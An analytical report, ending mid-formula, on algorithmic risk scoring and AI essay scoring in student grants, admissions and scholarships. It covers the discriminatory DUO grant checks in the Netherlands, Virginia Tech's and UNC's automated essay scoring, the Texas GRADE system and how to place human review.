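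The checks concerned a grant for students who live away from their parents. A student could claim it dishonestly by registering at a friend's or relative's address while still living with their parents. DUO's predecessor only compared the student's registered address with the parents', so anyone registered elsewhere passed. In 2007 welfare investigators in the east of the country reported that they regularly found such cases but had no power to act. In 2012 a change in the law gave DUO extra means of enforcement, and DUO began using the risk score that year.

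### The risk score

DUO later commissioned Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests software for bias, to study the check independently. The resulting report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), found that officials chose the criteria from experience, common sense and patterns they noticed in lists of students. Officials refined the weights in 2010 with data on 934 students, but nobody recorded how they had picked them. If those students came from groups that investigators already suspected, the score would have repeated those suspicions.

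The formula was:

score = education multiplier × (points for age and distance + points for age discrepancies)

Younger students and those registered close to their parents generally got more points. Students could get extra points if the ages in DUO's records and the population register didn't match. The multiplier depended on the type of course. This table applies it to a hypothetical student with 70 points:

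| Type of education | Multiplier | Score | Risk band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 | 84 | Very high |
| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 | 77 | High |
| University of applied sciences | 1.0 | 70 | High |
| Research university | 0.8 | 56 | Average |

Scores ran from 0 to 180. A score of 80 or more was "very high", 60 to 79 was "high", 40 to 59 was "average", 20 to 39 was "low" and 1 to 19 was "very low". A score of 0 meant the risk was unknown, usually because DUO had no address for the parents.

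Distance from the parents' home made the biggest difference to a student's score. The average score in 2014 was 28, but students who lived at a different address in their parents' postcode averaged 104, and those outside the postcode but within a kilometre of their parents averaged 86.

### From the list to the home visit

The score was decision support, because DUO's staff chose whom to check. They received a list of students for each region and first removed those their instructions exempted, including couples, single parents and residents of student houses. DUO had exempted student houses after checking 366 residents in Groningen in 2013. It found little misuse there, and the checks raised practical and legal difficulties.

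Staff then worked down the list from the highest score, but they could pick a student further down whose living situation looked unusual. They had instructions to look for students in the top three bands who were registered near their parents, with a family that had young children, or with elderly people who weren't relatives. Other signs included a crowded home and a journey of more than an hour and a half to college. The number of students they selected depended on how many visits outside firms could carry out in the region.

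Investigators from these firms visited the address and reported to DUO. They also spoke to neighbours, according to Ad Valvas' *First students to receive compensation for discrimination by DUO* (2025), an article in a university newspaper. If DUO decided that the student didn't live there, it could reclaim the grant and impose a fine. The student could file an objection with DUO and then go to court.

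A home visit is much more intrusive than the Norwegian loan fund's request for a tenancy agreement, and it can be inconclusive. In 2014, 12% of DUO's checks produced no clear result, for example because the student was out or refused entry. In 2019, 21% produced no clear result.

### How much misuse the checks found

DUO and the government's internal auditors also investigated random samples of grant recipients in 2014 and 2017. Algorithm Audit compared these samples with the students whom DUO had selected in the usual way:

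| How DUO chose the students | Checked | Misuse found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, 2014 | 387 | 14 | 3.6% |
| At random, 2017 | 293 | 11 | 3.8% |
| Score and staff selection, 2014 | 3,179 | 1,238 | 38.9% |
| Score and staff selection, 2019 | 934 | 330 | 35.3% |

The usual selection method found misuse about ten times as often as random checks. Algorithm Audit therefore called risk profiling effective. Like DUO, it used "effective" to mean better than random selection at finding misuse.

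These figures measure the score and the staff's choices together. The random samples test the score separately, because DUO investigated those students whatever their scores were. In the 2014 sample, DUO found misuse by seven of the 49 students with high or very high scores (14%) and seven of the other 338 (2%), so the score did help that year. In the 2017 sample, DUO found misuse less often among high-scoring students (two of 111, or 1.8%) than among the others (nine of 182, or 4.9%). The 2017 difference could easily be chance, but the sample gives no sign that the score still helped.

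In 2015 the Netherlands replaced the grant with loans for new students in higher education, which left mainly vocational students in the scheme. DUO considered adjusting the score but decided not to.

The evidence for the individual criteria was also weak. Younger students got more points, but in 2014 DUO found no misuse among the 24 sampled students aged 15 to 18, compared with 5% among those aged 21 or over. Five of the 21 students who lived just outside their parents' postcode and within a kilometre of them had misused the grant, which supported the use of distance. But in 2017 DUO found no misuse among the 52 sampled students who lived within two kilometres of their parents, the group with the highest distance scores. By the rule of three, the true rate of misuse in that group was probably below about 6%.

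The two samples together contain only 25 cases of misuse, so they are too small to show that a particular criterion was useless and far too small to justify six risk bands. Algorithm Audit thought a simple division into high and low risk had some support, but only for students in higher education.

### Migration background at each stage

The score used no information about a student's origin. But in June 2023, Dutch journalists reported that 367 (98%) of 376 students whom lawyers had represented in disputes over the grant had a migration background.

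The lawyers' clients were people whom DUO had accused, who had found a lawyer, and whose lawyer had answered the journalists' questions, so they were not a sample of all the students DUO checked. The figure also describes who the clients were, not how their cases ended, so we can't use it to estimate how many accusations were wrong.

Better evidence became available in May 2024, when the national statistics office supplied figures on the origins of more than 300,000 grant recipients. The figures were group totals, so the researchers never saw an individual student's background. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used these totals to follow groups of students through the process. The table shows the share of students with a non-European background, meaning that the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The 2019 figure for all recipients is an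 estimate from the published totals.

| Stage | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All grant recipients | 22% | 39% |
| High or very high score | 36% | 38% |
| Selected for a check | 63% | 69% |
| Cleared by the check | 46% | 59% |
| Misuse found | 86% | 76% |
| Objected to DUO's decision | 85% | 79% |

DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, so the objection stage didn't add to the disparity. It didn't reduce it either.

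The score produced unequal results because students' type of education and distance from their parents' home were related to their origin. In 2014, 63% of students on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European background, compared with 13% at research universities. The share was also much higher among students who lived close to their parents. Age partly offset this, because students with a non-European background were older on average and older students got fewer points.

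Overall, about 28% of students with a non-European background had a high or very high score in 2014, twice the rate for students of Dutch origin. In 2019 they were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to have one (a ratio of 0.9). The score was still not neutral. Many refugees and other migrants had no parental address on record and so got a score of 0, for unknown risk, which lowered the group's overall rate. Among students with a known risk, the published figures imply that 48% of those with a non-European background had a high or very high score, against 34% of all others.

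An agency may want to look for this kind of problem without collecting data on ethnicity. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tested a method that searches for groups whom an algorithm treats differently. They applied it to 2014 data on the education, age and distance of 214,599 students, but not their origin. The method divided the students into three groups. In one, of about 35,000 students, half had high-risk scores, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of the students in that group had a non-European background, well above the share in the others.

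The method would have given DUO a reason to investigate. But the group it identified mostly reflected the scoring rules, since it consisted largely of vocational students who lived near their parents. Someone still had to ask who those students were, and the statistics office provided that information.

### What staff selection added

In 2014, 74% of the students staff selected from the high-risk group had a non-European background. If staff had chosen at random from that group, the share would have been about 36%. Within the group, a student with a non-European background was 5.5 times as likely to be checked as a student of Dutch origin.

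The score could explain some of that gap, because staff started with the highest scores. But only 44% of students in the very high band had a non-European background, so the order of the list can't explain most of it. Staff selection added more to the unequal treatment than the software did. Across all grant recipients, the ratio rose from 2.0 after scoring to 6.2 after staff selection, and in 2019 it rose from 0.9 to 3.6.

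One likely reason is that staff counted distance twice. They had instructions to look for students registered near their parents, although the score already gave those students extra points. In 2014, students in their parents' postcode had 3.7 times the average score and 8.3 times the average chance of a check. Algorithm Audit saw this as a strong overreaction by staff. The instructions clearly pushed staff towards these students, but the comparison isn't conclusive, because DUO checked only about 1% of recipients, and selecting strictly by score would also have concentrated checks on the highest scorers.

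Other instructions may have had a similar effect. Staff looked for crowded homes and young students living with relatives, and they skipped student houses. They could also see each student's name. Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officers were prejudiced, but it didn't investigate how the disparity arose at this stage, so unconscious bias remains possible. It suggested hiding names and other irrelevant details, and recommended against using the same criterion at more than one stage.

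### How an effective check can discriminate

The findings that the check was effective and that it was discriminatory can both be true, because effectiveness here means how often a check found misuse, while discrimination depends on who was checked and whether there was a good enough reason for the difference. In 2014 DUO checked and cleared 1,566 students, more than it found to have misused the grant. A student with a non-European background was three times as likely as one of Dutch origin to have a visit that found nothing wrong.

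A defender of the check could point to its results for each group. The published shares imply that in 2014 about 60% of completed checks on students with a non-European background found misuse, compared with 17% for everyone else. In 2019 the figures were 51% and 32%. If staff had selected the first group on weaker evidence, we would expect those checks to find misuse less often. So it seems likely that staff were often responding to real signs of misuse.

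But the two groups of checks weren't comparable. In 2014 only about 8% of the checks on students with a non-European background involved students with scores from 1 to 59, compared with 41% of the checks on other students, and we would expect checks on lower scorers to find misuse less often. Algorithm Audit also couldn't examine whether investigators treated both groups alike during visits. The random samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common in either group. DUO found more misuse among the students it checked more often, and students of Dutch origin who misused the grant were less likely to be caught.

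European law can allow a neutral rule with unequal effects if it serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. Preventing misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, but DUO had little evidence that it needed these particular criteria. It had also never measured their effect on different groups. After a scandal over childcare benefits, it examined only whether the score used origin directly.

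DUO's *Intern onderzoek controle uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) quotes a report that DUO sent to the education minister more than a year before the journalists' story. In that report, DUO acknowledged a possible blind spot and proposed an outside investigation, but it had not begun the investigation when the story appeared.

### Apology and repayment

DUO stopped using the score on 21 June 2023, when the story broke. The minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, commissioned a separate investigation from the consultancy PwC, which had to rely on migration statistics for postcodes. PwC could not say with certainty that DUO had treated similar cases alike. On 1 March 2024 Dijkgraaf concluded that there had been indirect discrimination and apologised, as did the head of DUO. The figures on students' actual origins came two months later and made the evidence much stronger.

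The Dutch Data Protection Authority also investigated the check. According to Holstege and colleagues, the authority's chair warned in an interview that discriminatory rule-based algorithms were "around every corner" in the government's executive agencies.

In November 2024 the cabinet decided to repay the fines and reclaimed grants from 2012 to 2023. According to *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug*, a report in the magazine LINDA., the ministry's reason was that the discriminatory selection made the evidence of fraud unlawful in every case. Students therefore get their money back whether or not they lived at their registered address.

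The ministry expected the operation to cost €61 million, or about €6,000 for each of the roughly 10,000 people affected. Ad Valvas reported in February 2025 that a first €200,000 was going to several dozen students. DUO started paying out the main scheme in September 2025, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2025), a notice in the government gazette. The notice exempts the repayments from the savings limit for people on social assistance, so former students won't lose benefits because they were repaid.

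Some people also want compensation for the harm that the fines and repayment demands caused. In April 2026, the education minister told parliament in a letter that many current and former students reported mental health problems as a result (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). The government planned to pay €2,000 in damages to students who had been fined, according to a motion that a member of parliament proposed that month, *Motie van het lid Boomsma* (Boomsma, 2026).

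Repaying everyone means giving money to some people who did misuse the grant, which taxpayers may reasonably dislike. The alternative is to reopen about 10,000 cases and try to establish where students were living as long ago as 2012. DUO would often have little evidence except the visit reports, which the ministry considers unlawful evidence. Repaying everyone is more practical, and honest students don't have to prove their case again. But it does nothing for students whom investigators visited and cleared, because they have no fine or reclaimed grant to recover.

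### Random checks since 2023

DUO now chooses students at random. Staff remove only vulnerable people from the selection, such as those in care institutions, sheltered housing or crisis shelters. DUO can now check residents of student houses too. It has arranged training for the outside investigators and decided to evaluate every visit.

Random selection removes the unequal treatment at the selection stage, but it finds much less misuse per check. At the 2014 rate, 1,000 random checks would find about 36 cases, compared with 389 under the old method. DUO would need about 34,000 random checks to find as many cases as it did in 2014. For each case it found, it would also check and clear about 27 students, instead of 1.3.

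DUO could reduce that burden by asking for documents first and visiting only if they left serious doubt. With enough results from the random checks, it could also test a new score. At the same rate of misuse, 3,000 checks would find about 108 cases, over four times as many as the two earlier samples combined, and DUO could judge much better whether distance still predicts misuse.

DUO and the ministry are working on a new process for these checks (Ministerie van OCW, 2026). If it includes a risk score, DUO should measure the results by migration background both after scoring and after staff make their selection. In 2019, testing only the score would have given the ratio of 0.9, and DUO could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

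## Scoring applicants for admission and college scholarships

A college that doubts an essay score can only ask for another opinion, whereas DUO could send someone to check a student's address. Virginia Tech used to get that second opinion from a person, but since autumn 2025 it has usually come from an AI model.

### Virginia Tech's essay readers

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Under the old process, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Now one person and one AI model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the two scores differ by more than two points, according to Virginia Tech's *Updates to 2025-26 undergraduate admissions process*. Staff still make every admission decision, and the university describes the AI's role as confirming the human score.

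The university received 57,622 applications in the previous cycle, or about 230,000 essays. At two minutes each, one person would need about 7,700 hours to read them all, which is close to the 8,000 hours Espinoza told Gecker the AI would save. But the narrower threshold sends more essays to an extra reader. If the two readers' errors are unrelated and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the old threshold would send about 6% of essays to an extra reader and the new one about 35%. The additional reading would take about 2,200 hours, reducing the saving to about 5,500 hours.

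The threshold is good at catching an isolated scoring mistake. If a tired reader gives a 4 to an essay that deserves a 9, the AI will probably score it much higher and a second person will read it. But the threshold can't catch a bias that the reader and the AI share. If both undervalue essays about working in a family shop, their scores will match and the essays won't get a second reader.

Shared errors also make the process look better than it is. If each reader's errors have standard deviation *σ* and the correlation between them is *ρ*, the standard deviation of the difference between their scores is

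*σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*))

When the standard deviation of each reader's errors (*σ*) is 1.5, raising the correlation between the two readers' errors (*ρ*) from 0 to 0.75 cuts the share of essays that get an extra reader from 35% to 6%, without making either reader more accurate. Virginia Tech has some reason to worry about this, because its researchers trained the model on past applicants' essays and the university's scoring guide, so the model may have learned the human readers' habits, good and bad.

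A consistent two-point penalty against one group would also fall within the threshold. The effect depends on how the university combines two close scores, which its announcement doesn't explain. If it averages them, each affected essay loses one point.

Virginia Tech says that its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness over three years, but it doesn't appear to have published any accuracy figures. The closest public evidence is a 2023 study, *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*. Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads the Virginia Tech team, contributed to it. The University of Colorado Boulder reported that the AI models' assessments of qualities such as willingness to help others largely matched those of human readers. This result is encouraging, but the study didn't test the system Virginia Tech now uses.

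The university expected to send decisions in late January 2026, a month earlier than usual. It doesn't seem to have published any results from that first cycle, such as how many essays went to a second person, or whether that person usually sided with the AI. The university could also ask two people to independently score a random 1,000 essays that would normally get only one human reader. This would take about 33 extra hours and would show whether the AI agrees with a person as often as two people agree with each other.

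### How closely readers agree

Researchers usually measure agreement on essay scores with quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the actual differences between two readers with the differences we would expect if someone shuffled their scores:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference with shuffled scores)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Squaring makes a three-point disagreement count nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. Here is a made-up example:

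| Essay | Human score | AI score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| E | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The average squared difference is 1.8. If the scores were shuffled, it would be 5.4, so kappa is 1 − 1.8/5.4, or 0.67. The correlation is much higher, at 0.94, because it measures only whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. A vendor that reports only a correlation can therefore hide that its software marks everything close to the middle.

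Virginia Tech's threshold would not detect the problem either. The human and AI scores for each essay differ by no more than two points, so none of these essays would get a second human reader. But the gap between the best and worst essays is six points in the human scores and only two in the AI scores.

Li and colleagues cite 0.70 as the preferred kappa between automated and human scores. When Corsi and colleagues tested models on UK psychology assignments, the highest kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. OpenAI's model had the highest kappa at Cambridge, and Anthropic's had the highest at the other two universities.

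Human markers may not agree with each other much more than the models agree with them. Corsi and colleagues cite an older study of university examinations in which the correlation between two markers working independently ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. The strongest single model's rank correlation with the human marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, which is within that range, but only 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan. The comparison is rough because each assignment in the new study had only one final human mark.

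The models' marks bunched toward the middle of the scale. On average, they gave work that had failed or barely passed about 12 points too many out of 100, and first-class work about 12 too few. Explicitly telling the models to avoid bunching their marks didn't improve any model's accuracy. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% we would expect if their errors were independent. These shared errors matter for Virginia Tech because, according to Espinoza, its AI reader takes a majority vote among three language models, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

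Virginia Tech's reader may do better than these models, which had no example essays to learn from. Li and colleagues found that agreement tended to be higher when models had a detailed scoring guide and examples. But in the UK tests the full scoring guide improved none of the models and made Google's worse, so a college has to test its own combination of model, instructions and essays.

Models may have particular difficulty scoring short essays. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* that models without special training tended to score short or underdeveloped essays higher than people did. This could matter at Virginia Tech, which limits each answer to 120 words.

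### Essays that AI has written

AI models also seem to give higher marks to polished writing, which a chatbot can produce in seconds. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, mostly concerning vocabulary, sentence structure and writing errors. The human marks were reliably related to five of these features, and the models' combined marks to 20.

In *AI-generated Essays* (2024), expert raters for the GRE, an exam for US graduate school applicants, scored essays by several language models without knowing that AI had written them. The average scores were between 4 and 5 out of 6, or competent to generally thoughtful. Human readers therefore won't reliably mark these essays down. Automated scorers would probably rate them higher still, although this is an inference from how they reward polish in students' work.

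If so, Virginia Tech's threshold gives little protection, since the person and the AI may both score the essay well. An applicant who writes honestly but awkwardly is then at a disadvantage to one who pastes in a chatbot's answer. Some colleges are asking for less writing instead. Georgia Tech and the University of Georgia dropped their additional essays in August 2026, as 95.5 WSB reported in *Georgia Tech joins UGA in dropping additional application essays* (2026). Georgia Tech said it wanted to simplify the application.

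### North Carolina's writing score

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has scored essays automatically since 2019, but only for the quality of the writing. It uses Project Essay Grade, a program from the company Measurement Incorporated. According to *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), in the student newspaper The Daily Tar Heel, the program measures features of an essay and predicts the score a human grader would give it. The features include grammar, vocabulary, sentence structure and length, and the score runs from 1 to 4.

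UNC ran two pilots before adopting an AI program to score applicants' writing. The university trained the program on scores from its strongest evaluators, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The contract allowed up to $53,000 for the 2024–25 cycle, which is probably less than a dollar per applicant. Staff still read every essay for its content and can override the score.

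This division of labour is sensible because the software does the part that is easiest to describe in rules. But no person routinely scores the same quality, so a second look can't be triggered by two scores disagreeing. A wrong score is corrected only if a reader notices that it seems wrong and decides it is worth changing.

Rachelle Feldman, who oversees enrolment at UNC, told The Daily Tar Heel that she didn't think a decision would ever depend on the score alone. But it could still matter for applicants near the cut-off, and a single point on the four-point scale might have lost someone a place in January 2023. That month, the admissions office needed to change about 1,300 provisional decisions to meet its targets, including moving 700 North Carolina residents from admission to the waiting list or refusal. In presentations, staff were told to pay attention to the automated essay score,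 along with applicants' activities and personal qualities, when choosing whom to move, according to the newspaper's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025).

UNC would not at first name the software. The Daily Tar Heel's editorial *The admissions process is compromised by AI and the Board of Trustees* (2025) then attributed the scores to Reader AI, a different product that summarises documents. If UNC had described the system to applicants from the start, they would have known what it measured and might have been less alarmed.

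### Transcripts and summaries

Reading transcripts suits AI much better because anyone can compare the result with the original. Richard Clark of Georgia Tech told Gecker that AI would "kill" the delays and inevitable errors of manual entry. The university hopes to extend its tool from transfer students' transcripts to all high school transcripts. Clark gave no error rate for the AI or for the staff it replaces.

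A small error rate per course can affect a lot of students. If a transcript lists 40 courses and the software reads each correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, about a third of transcripts will contain at least one mistake. At 99.9%, about 4% will. A college should therefore ask vendors what share of transcripts their software reads without any errors. Even a correctly read transcript can lead to the wrong credit, because deciding whether courses at two colleges are equivalent takes more judgement than reading them.

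Summaries are riskier because their worst errors are omissions. Stony Brook hopes AI summaries will draw attention to circumstances such as an illness or a death in the family. If the summary leaves out the illness, an officer who relies on it will see only the poor grades. At North Carolina State University, AI summarises key data from the application and transcript, but a person reads the essay and reviews the whole application, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. This protects the student as long as the person reads the original documents.

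### The GRADE system at Texas

Between 2013 and 2019, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used software to sort its PhD applicants. The system, called GRADE, didn't try to predict who would do well in the PhD. It predicted whom the admissions committee would admit, based on 1,467 applications from the previous four years. Waters and Miikkulainen (2013), in *GRADE*, describe its first full season, when it gave each of 588 applicants a score from 0 to 5:

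| GRADE's prediction | Applicants | What the committee did first |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to be admitted | 27 | A quick check |
| Uncertain | 148 | A full review |
| Likely to be rejected | 413 | A quick check |

A quick check took about a fifth as long as a full review. If the reviewer disagreed with the score, the applicant got a full review. The developers estimated that the committee spent 145 hours on reviews instead of 549.

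GRADE predicted 87.1% of the committee's decisions correctly. The developers pointed out that predicting rejection for everyone would have been right 84.4% of the time, so GRADE made about 16 more correct predictions. They emphasized instead that GRADE could identify roughly half of the rejected applicants while rejecting almost nobody the committee admitted.

Even that result is hard to trust, because the committee had seen GRADE's scores. If the software underrated a good applicant and a hurried reviewer accepted the low score, the rejection would count as a correct prediction. The department had run a better test in 2012, when reviewers did not see GRADE's output, but the published accuracy figures come from 2013.

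The software also lacked important information, including publications and awards. It did not use applicants' statements because they didn't help it predict decisions. Its scores differed most from reviewers' judgments for applicants it scored very low and reviewers considered average. The department told reviewers to look out for the missing information, but these applicants were in the group that got only a quick check.

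The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020 and announced this in December, after graduate students criticised the system online. It said it had phased GRADE out because of the system's potential to encode bias. The university later said instead that changes in data and software had made the system hard to maintain. Both statements appear in The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020). Both reasons could be true, but we can't tell which led to the decision.

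Risto Miikkulainen, one of the developers, replied that GRADE had added no bias as far as they could measure. When the developers gave it applicants' gender and ethnic origin, it put zero weight on both. The zero weights do not rule out bias, because GRADE's statistical method drops any feature that adds little to the others, and it kept only 58 of 427. If an applicant's college or the wording of their references already reflected their gender or ethnicity, the software could ignore both and still score groups unequally. Manish Raghavan, a researcher on algorithmic bias, told Inside Higher Ed that he was surprised nobody seemed to have compared the scores of different groups.

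### Unequal errors between groups

An AI reader can be accurate on average and still be much less accurate for some applicants. On assignments that human markers scored in the 60s, the combined models that Corsi and colleagues tested were off by an average of 2.4 points at Cambridge and 5.4 at Manchester Metropolitan. The difference may come from the assignments or the human marking, so it isn't evidence of bias against a type of student. But it shows that accuracy in one population may not hold in another, even for work of the same standard.

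UNC sends essays to its contractor without identifying information, but a model can often infer a writer's background from the text. Corsi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI scores varied with the writer's gender, race or first language, most strongly when the model inferred the trait correctly.

The 2023 study of personal qualities had a more reassuring result, as the AI seemed to credit these qualities evenly across demographic groups. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal errors. If the AI overrated half of one group and underrated the other half, the errors could cancel out in the group's average.

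A college can compare the gap between AI and human scores for each group. A larger gap for one group may come from bias in the human readers rather than the AI. To check, a panel that sees neither score could read a random sample of essays from each group. The earlier warning about small samples applies here, so the college may need to draw extra essays from smaller groups.

### Chance near the cut-off

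Two similarly accurate models can rank the same applicant differently. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective US university using the same method and the same kinds of information, but trained them on slightly different past data. The models performed about equally well overall, yet they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking.

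If a college admitted people by score alone, the batch of data used to train the model would affect who got in. Suppose two models trained on different batches produce scores that follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.9, and the college admits the top 10%. About three in ten of the applicants admitted under one model would be rejected under the other. Those rejected would have no way of knowing that a different batch of training data would have got them in.

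At the university in the study, staff made the decisions and used no cut-off score. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores to show staff. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when staff saw the higher score. This is good news for applicants, but it leaves the software's value unclear. Staff may have corrected for bad scores or paid little attention to any of the scores.

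*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) analyses a further weakness of models that predict admission decisions. When places are limited, the right prediction for one applicant depends on who else applies. In the paper's example, a music programme wants equal numbers of violinists and cellists but is short of cellists, so it fills the spare places with bass players. If one more cellist applies, the programme admits the cellist and a previously rejected violinist in place of two bass players. The correct prediction for those bass players changes even though their applications are the same.

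Researchers using data from New York City high schools found that predictions became less accurate as applicants became less like those in the training data. Accuracy fell more at schools whose admission rules made decisions depend more on the mix of applicants. GRADE had this weakness. It gave applicants in artificial intelligence lower scores because the department had received many strong ones in the past, and it would have kept doing so after demand changed until someone retrained it. A college that knows its own admission rule can avoid much of this problem by applying the rule to the actual applicants.

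### The case for AI readers

The consistency that Espinoza praised is real. When Corsi and colleagues had each model mark 165 assignments five times, between 87% and 99% of the assignments kept the same degree class, depending on the model. An applicant's score from such a model depends very little on when it marks the essay. Faster decisions also give students more time to compare offers and arrange aid.

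Relying on human readers also has drawbacks. Virginia Tech had 200 people reading essays, at about two minutes per essay. Ava Butzu, a former Michigan admissions counsellor, told The Daily Tar Heel that she sometimes hated the drudgery of reading applications, but worried that AI would take some of the humanity out of the process. Common App, the shared application platform, received 9.4 million first-year applications in 2025–26, 5% more than the year before. If applicants use AI to apply to more colleges, human readers will have even less time for each application.

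However, 200 people don't all have the same faults. Students may also write less openly if they expect a machine to score them, or learn to write whatever the machine rewards. Many feel that a personal essay deserves a person's attention, which is a reasonable objection even if the AI scores are accurate.

AI seems easiest to justify as a second reader for essays, if the college keeps some random pairs of human readers for comparison. The case for using AI as the only reader is weak while the published agreement figures are so uneven. A college could reasonably give AI much more of the work of reading transcripts, where staff can check its answers.

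### Scholarships that depend on predicted enrolment

Some scholarship software has a different aim. It predicts how likely an admitted student is to enrol at different prices, so that the college can offer money where it will attract the most students or tuition revenue. For a college that charges $30,000 and is considering a $10,000 scholarship, two hypothetical students might look like this:

| | Lives nearby, few other options | Has good offers elsewhere |
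|---|---|---|
| Chance of enrolling without the scholarship | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of enrolling with it | 85% | 60% |
| Expected revenue without it | $24,000 | $6,000 |
| Expected revenue with it | $17,000 | $12,000 |

The college gains by offering the scholarship to the second student and nothing to the first. In general, with tuition *T*, a scholarship *d*, and enrolment chances *p*₀ without it and *p*₁ with it, an offer raises revenue only if

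*p*₁(*T* − *d*) > *p*₀*T*

Here the scholarship has to make the student at least one and a half times as likely to enrol. A student who is already very likely to enrol can't meet that condition, however much they need the money.

Both predictions in this example could be accurate, so an audit that compared predicted with actual enrolment would find nothing wrong. The problem is using scholarships to increase enrolment rather than to help students graduate. The $10,000 would do more good for the first student if it let them work fewer hours and so raised their chance of graduating from 50% to 65%, while the second student would probably graduate from any college.

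The college can reply that it has to fill its places and that the extra $6,000 it expects from the second student can pay for other students' grants. This is a fair defence if the college does spend the money that way. It could also cover financial need first and use the predictions only for the remaining budget. If it advertises a scholarship as a reward for merit, it should publish the criteria and follow them, since otherwise a student can't tell whether they were wrongly refused.

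Predictions can also help students directly. Georgia Tech is testing a tool to find low-income students who could get a Pell Grant but may not realise it. A mistake might mean that a student gets an unnecessary email, or that the tool misses an eligible student, who is no worse off than before.

### The request to the Government Accountability Office

On 7 September 2026 Tim Walberg, chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, asked GAO to examine AI in admissions and college scholarships. He asked how widely colleges use it and how they check that its results are accurate and impartial. He also asked how selected colleges detect applicants' own use of AI, and how well their methods work.

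GAO's reviews often take a year or more, so colleges will probably finish another admissions cycle before it reports. The question about checking is the most useful of the three, because colleges have published little about it. GAO could ask each college for its agreement figures, broken down by group, and for the share of AI scores that staff changed. The letter's question about how colleges use AI to select scholarship recipients is broad enough to cover software that sets scholarships by predicted enrolment, though the letter doesn't specifically mention such software.

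## Where to place human review and whether reviewers catch errors

A college that uses software to score applications or award aid has to decide which results a person will examine. Staff time is limited, and someone who reads thousands of correct results in a row may stop looking for mistakes. The choice also determines which students' results a reviewer can correct.

### Five positions for review

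We can compare the options using the earlier pool of 10,000 aid applications, in which the software flags 270 of the 300 fraudulent applications and 194 genuine ones. Suppose the college refuses every flagged applicant and a review costs $50.

| What staff review | Errors they can reach | Errors they can't reach | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | All 194 wrongful refusals and 30 wrongful awards | Errors that leave no trace in the evidence | $500,000 |
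| Every adverse decision | The 194 wrongful refusals | The 30 wrongful awards | $23,200 |
| Uncertain cases | Errors where the software reports doubt | Confident errors | $50,000 if 1,000 cases are uncertain |
| Cases where two assessments disagree | Errors that only one assessment makes | Errors that both make | $25,000 if 5% disagree, plus a second assessment of all 10,000 |
| Appeals only | Refusals that students contest | Wrongful awards, and refusals that students accept | About $1,000 if 10% of the 194 appeal |

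If an aid office reviewed every case, most of the money would go on applications the software has approved. Checking those 9,536 approvals would cost $476,800 and could prevent at most $150,000 of wrongful awards. Checking the 464 refusals would cost $23,200 and could prevent $3.88 million of harm to students. An office with limited time should therefore start with adverse decisions, including reduced awards, which a review of refusals alone would miss.

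Comparing two assessments, as Virginia Tech does with essay scores, works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two programs each get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer checks only the cases where they disagree. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of cases and make the same mistake on 0.25%. If half of each program's errors are shared, they will disagree on 5% and make the same mistake on 2.5%. The reviewer then has almost half as many cases to check, but ten times as many errors go undetected.

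Appeals take the college little work because students find the errors. None of the five positions for human review helps a student who gives up after being asked for documents, unless the college reviews abandoned applications.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a common vocabulary for human oversight. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall results. These labels don't specify which exceptions the person sees, so a college needs to specify them when it describes its safeguards.

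### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a program should hand a case over instead of deciding it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for choosing between two answers. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and handing the case over counts as a loss of *c*, the program should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − *c*. For example, if *c* is 0.2, the program must be more than 80% confident.

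Student aid needs a version with unequal costs. As before, *p* is the probability that the applicant is ineligible, *R* is the cost of a wrongful refusal ($20,000) and *A* is the cost of a wrongful award ($5,000). Let *k* be the cost of a review ($50), and suppose for now that reviewers are always right. The expected costs are:

- *pA* for paying automatically
- (1 − *p*)*R* for refusing automatically
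- *k* for a review

Paying automatically is cheaper than a review when *pA* < *k*, so

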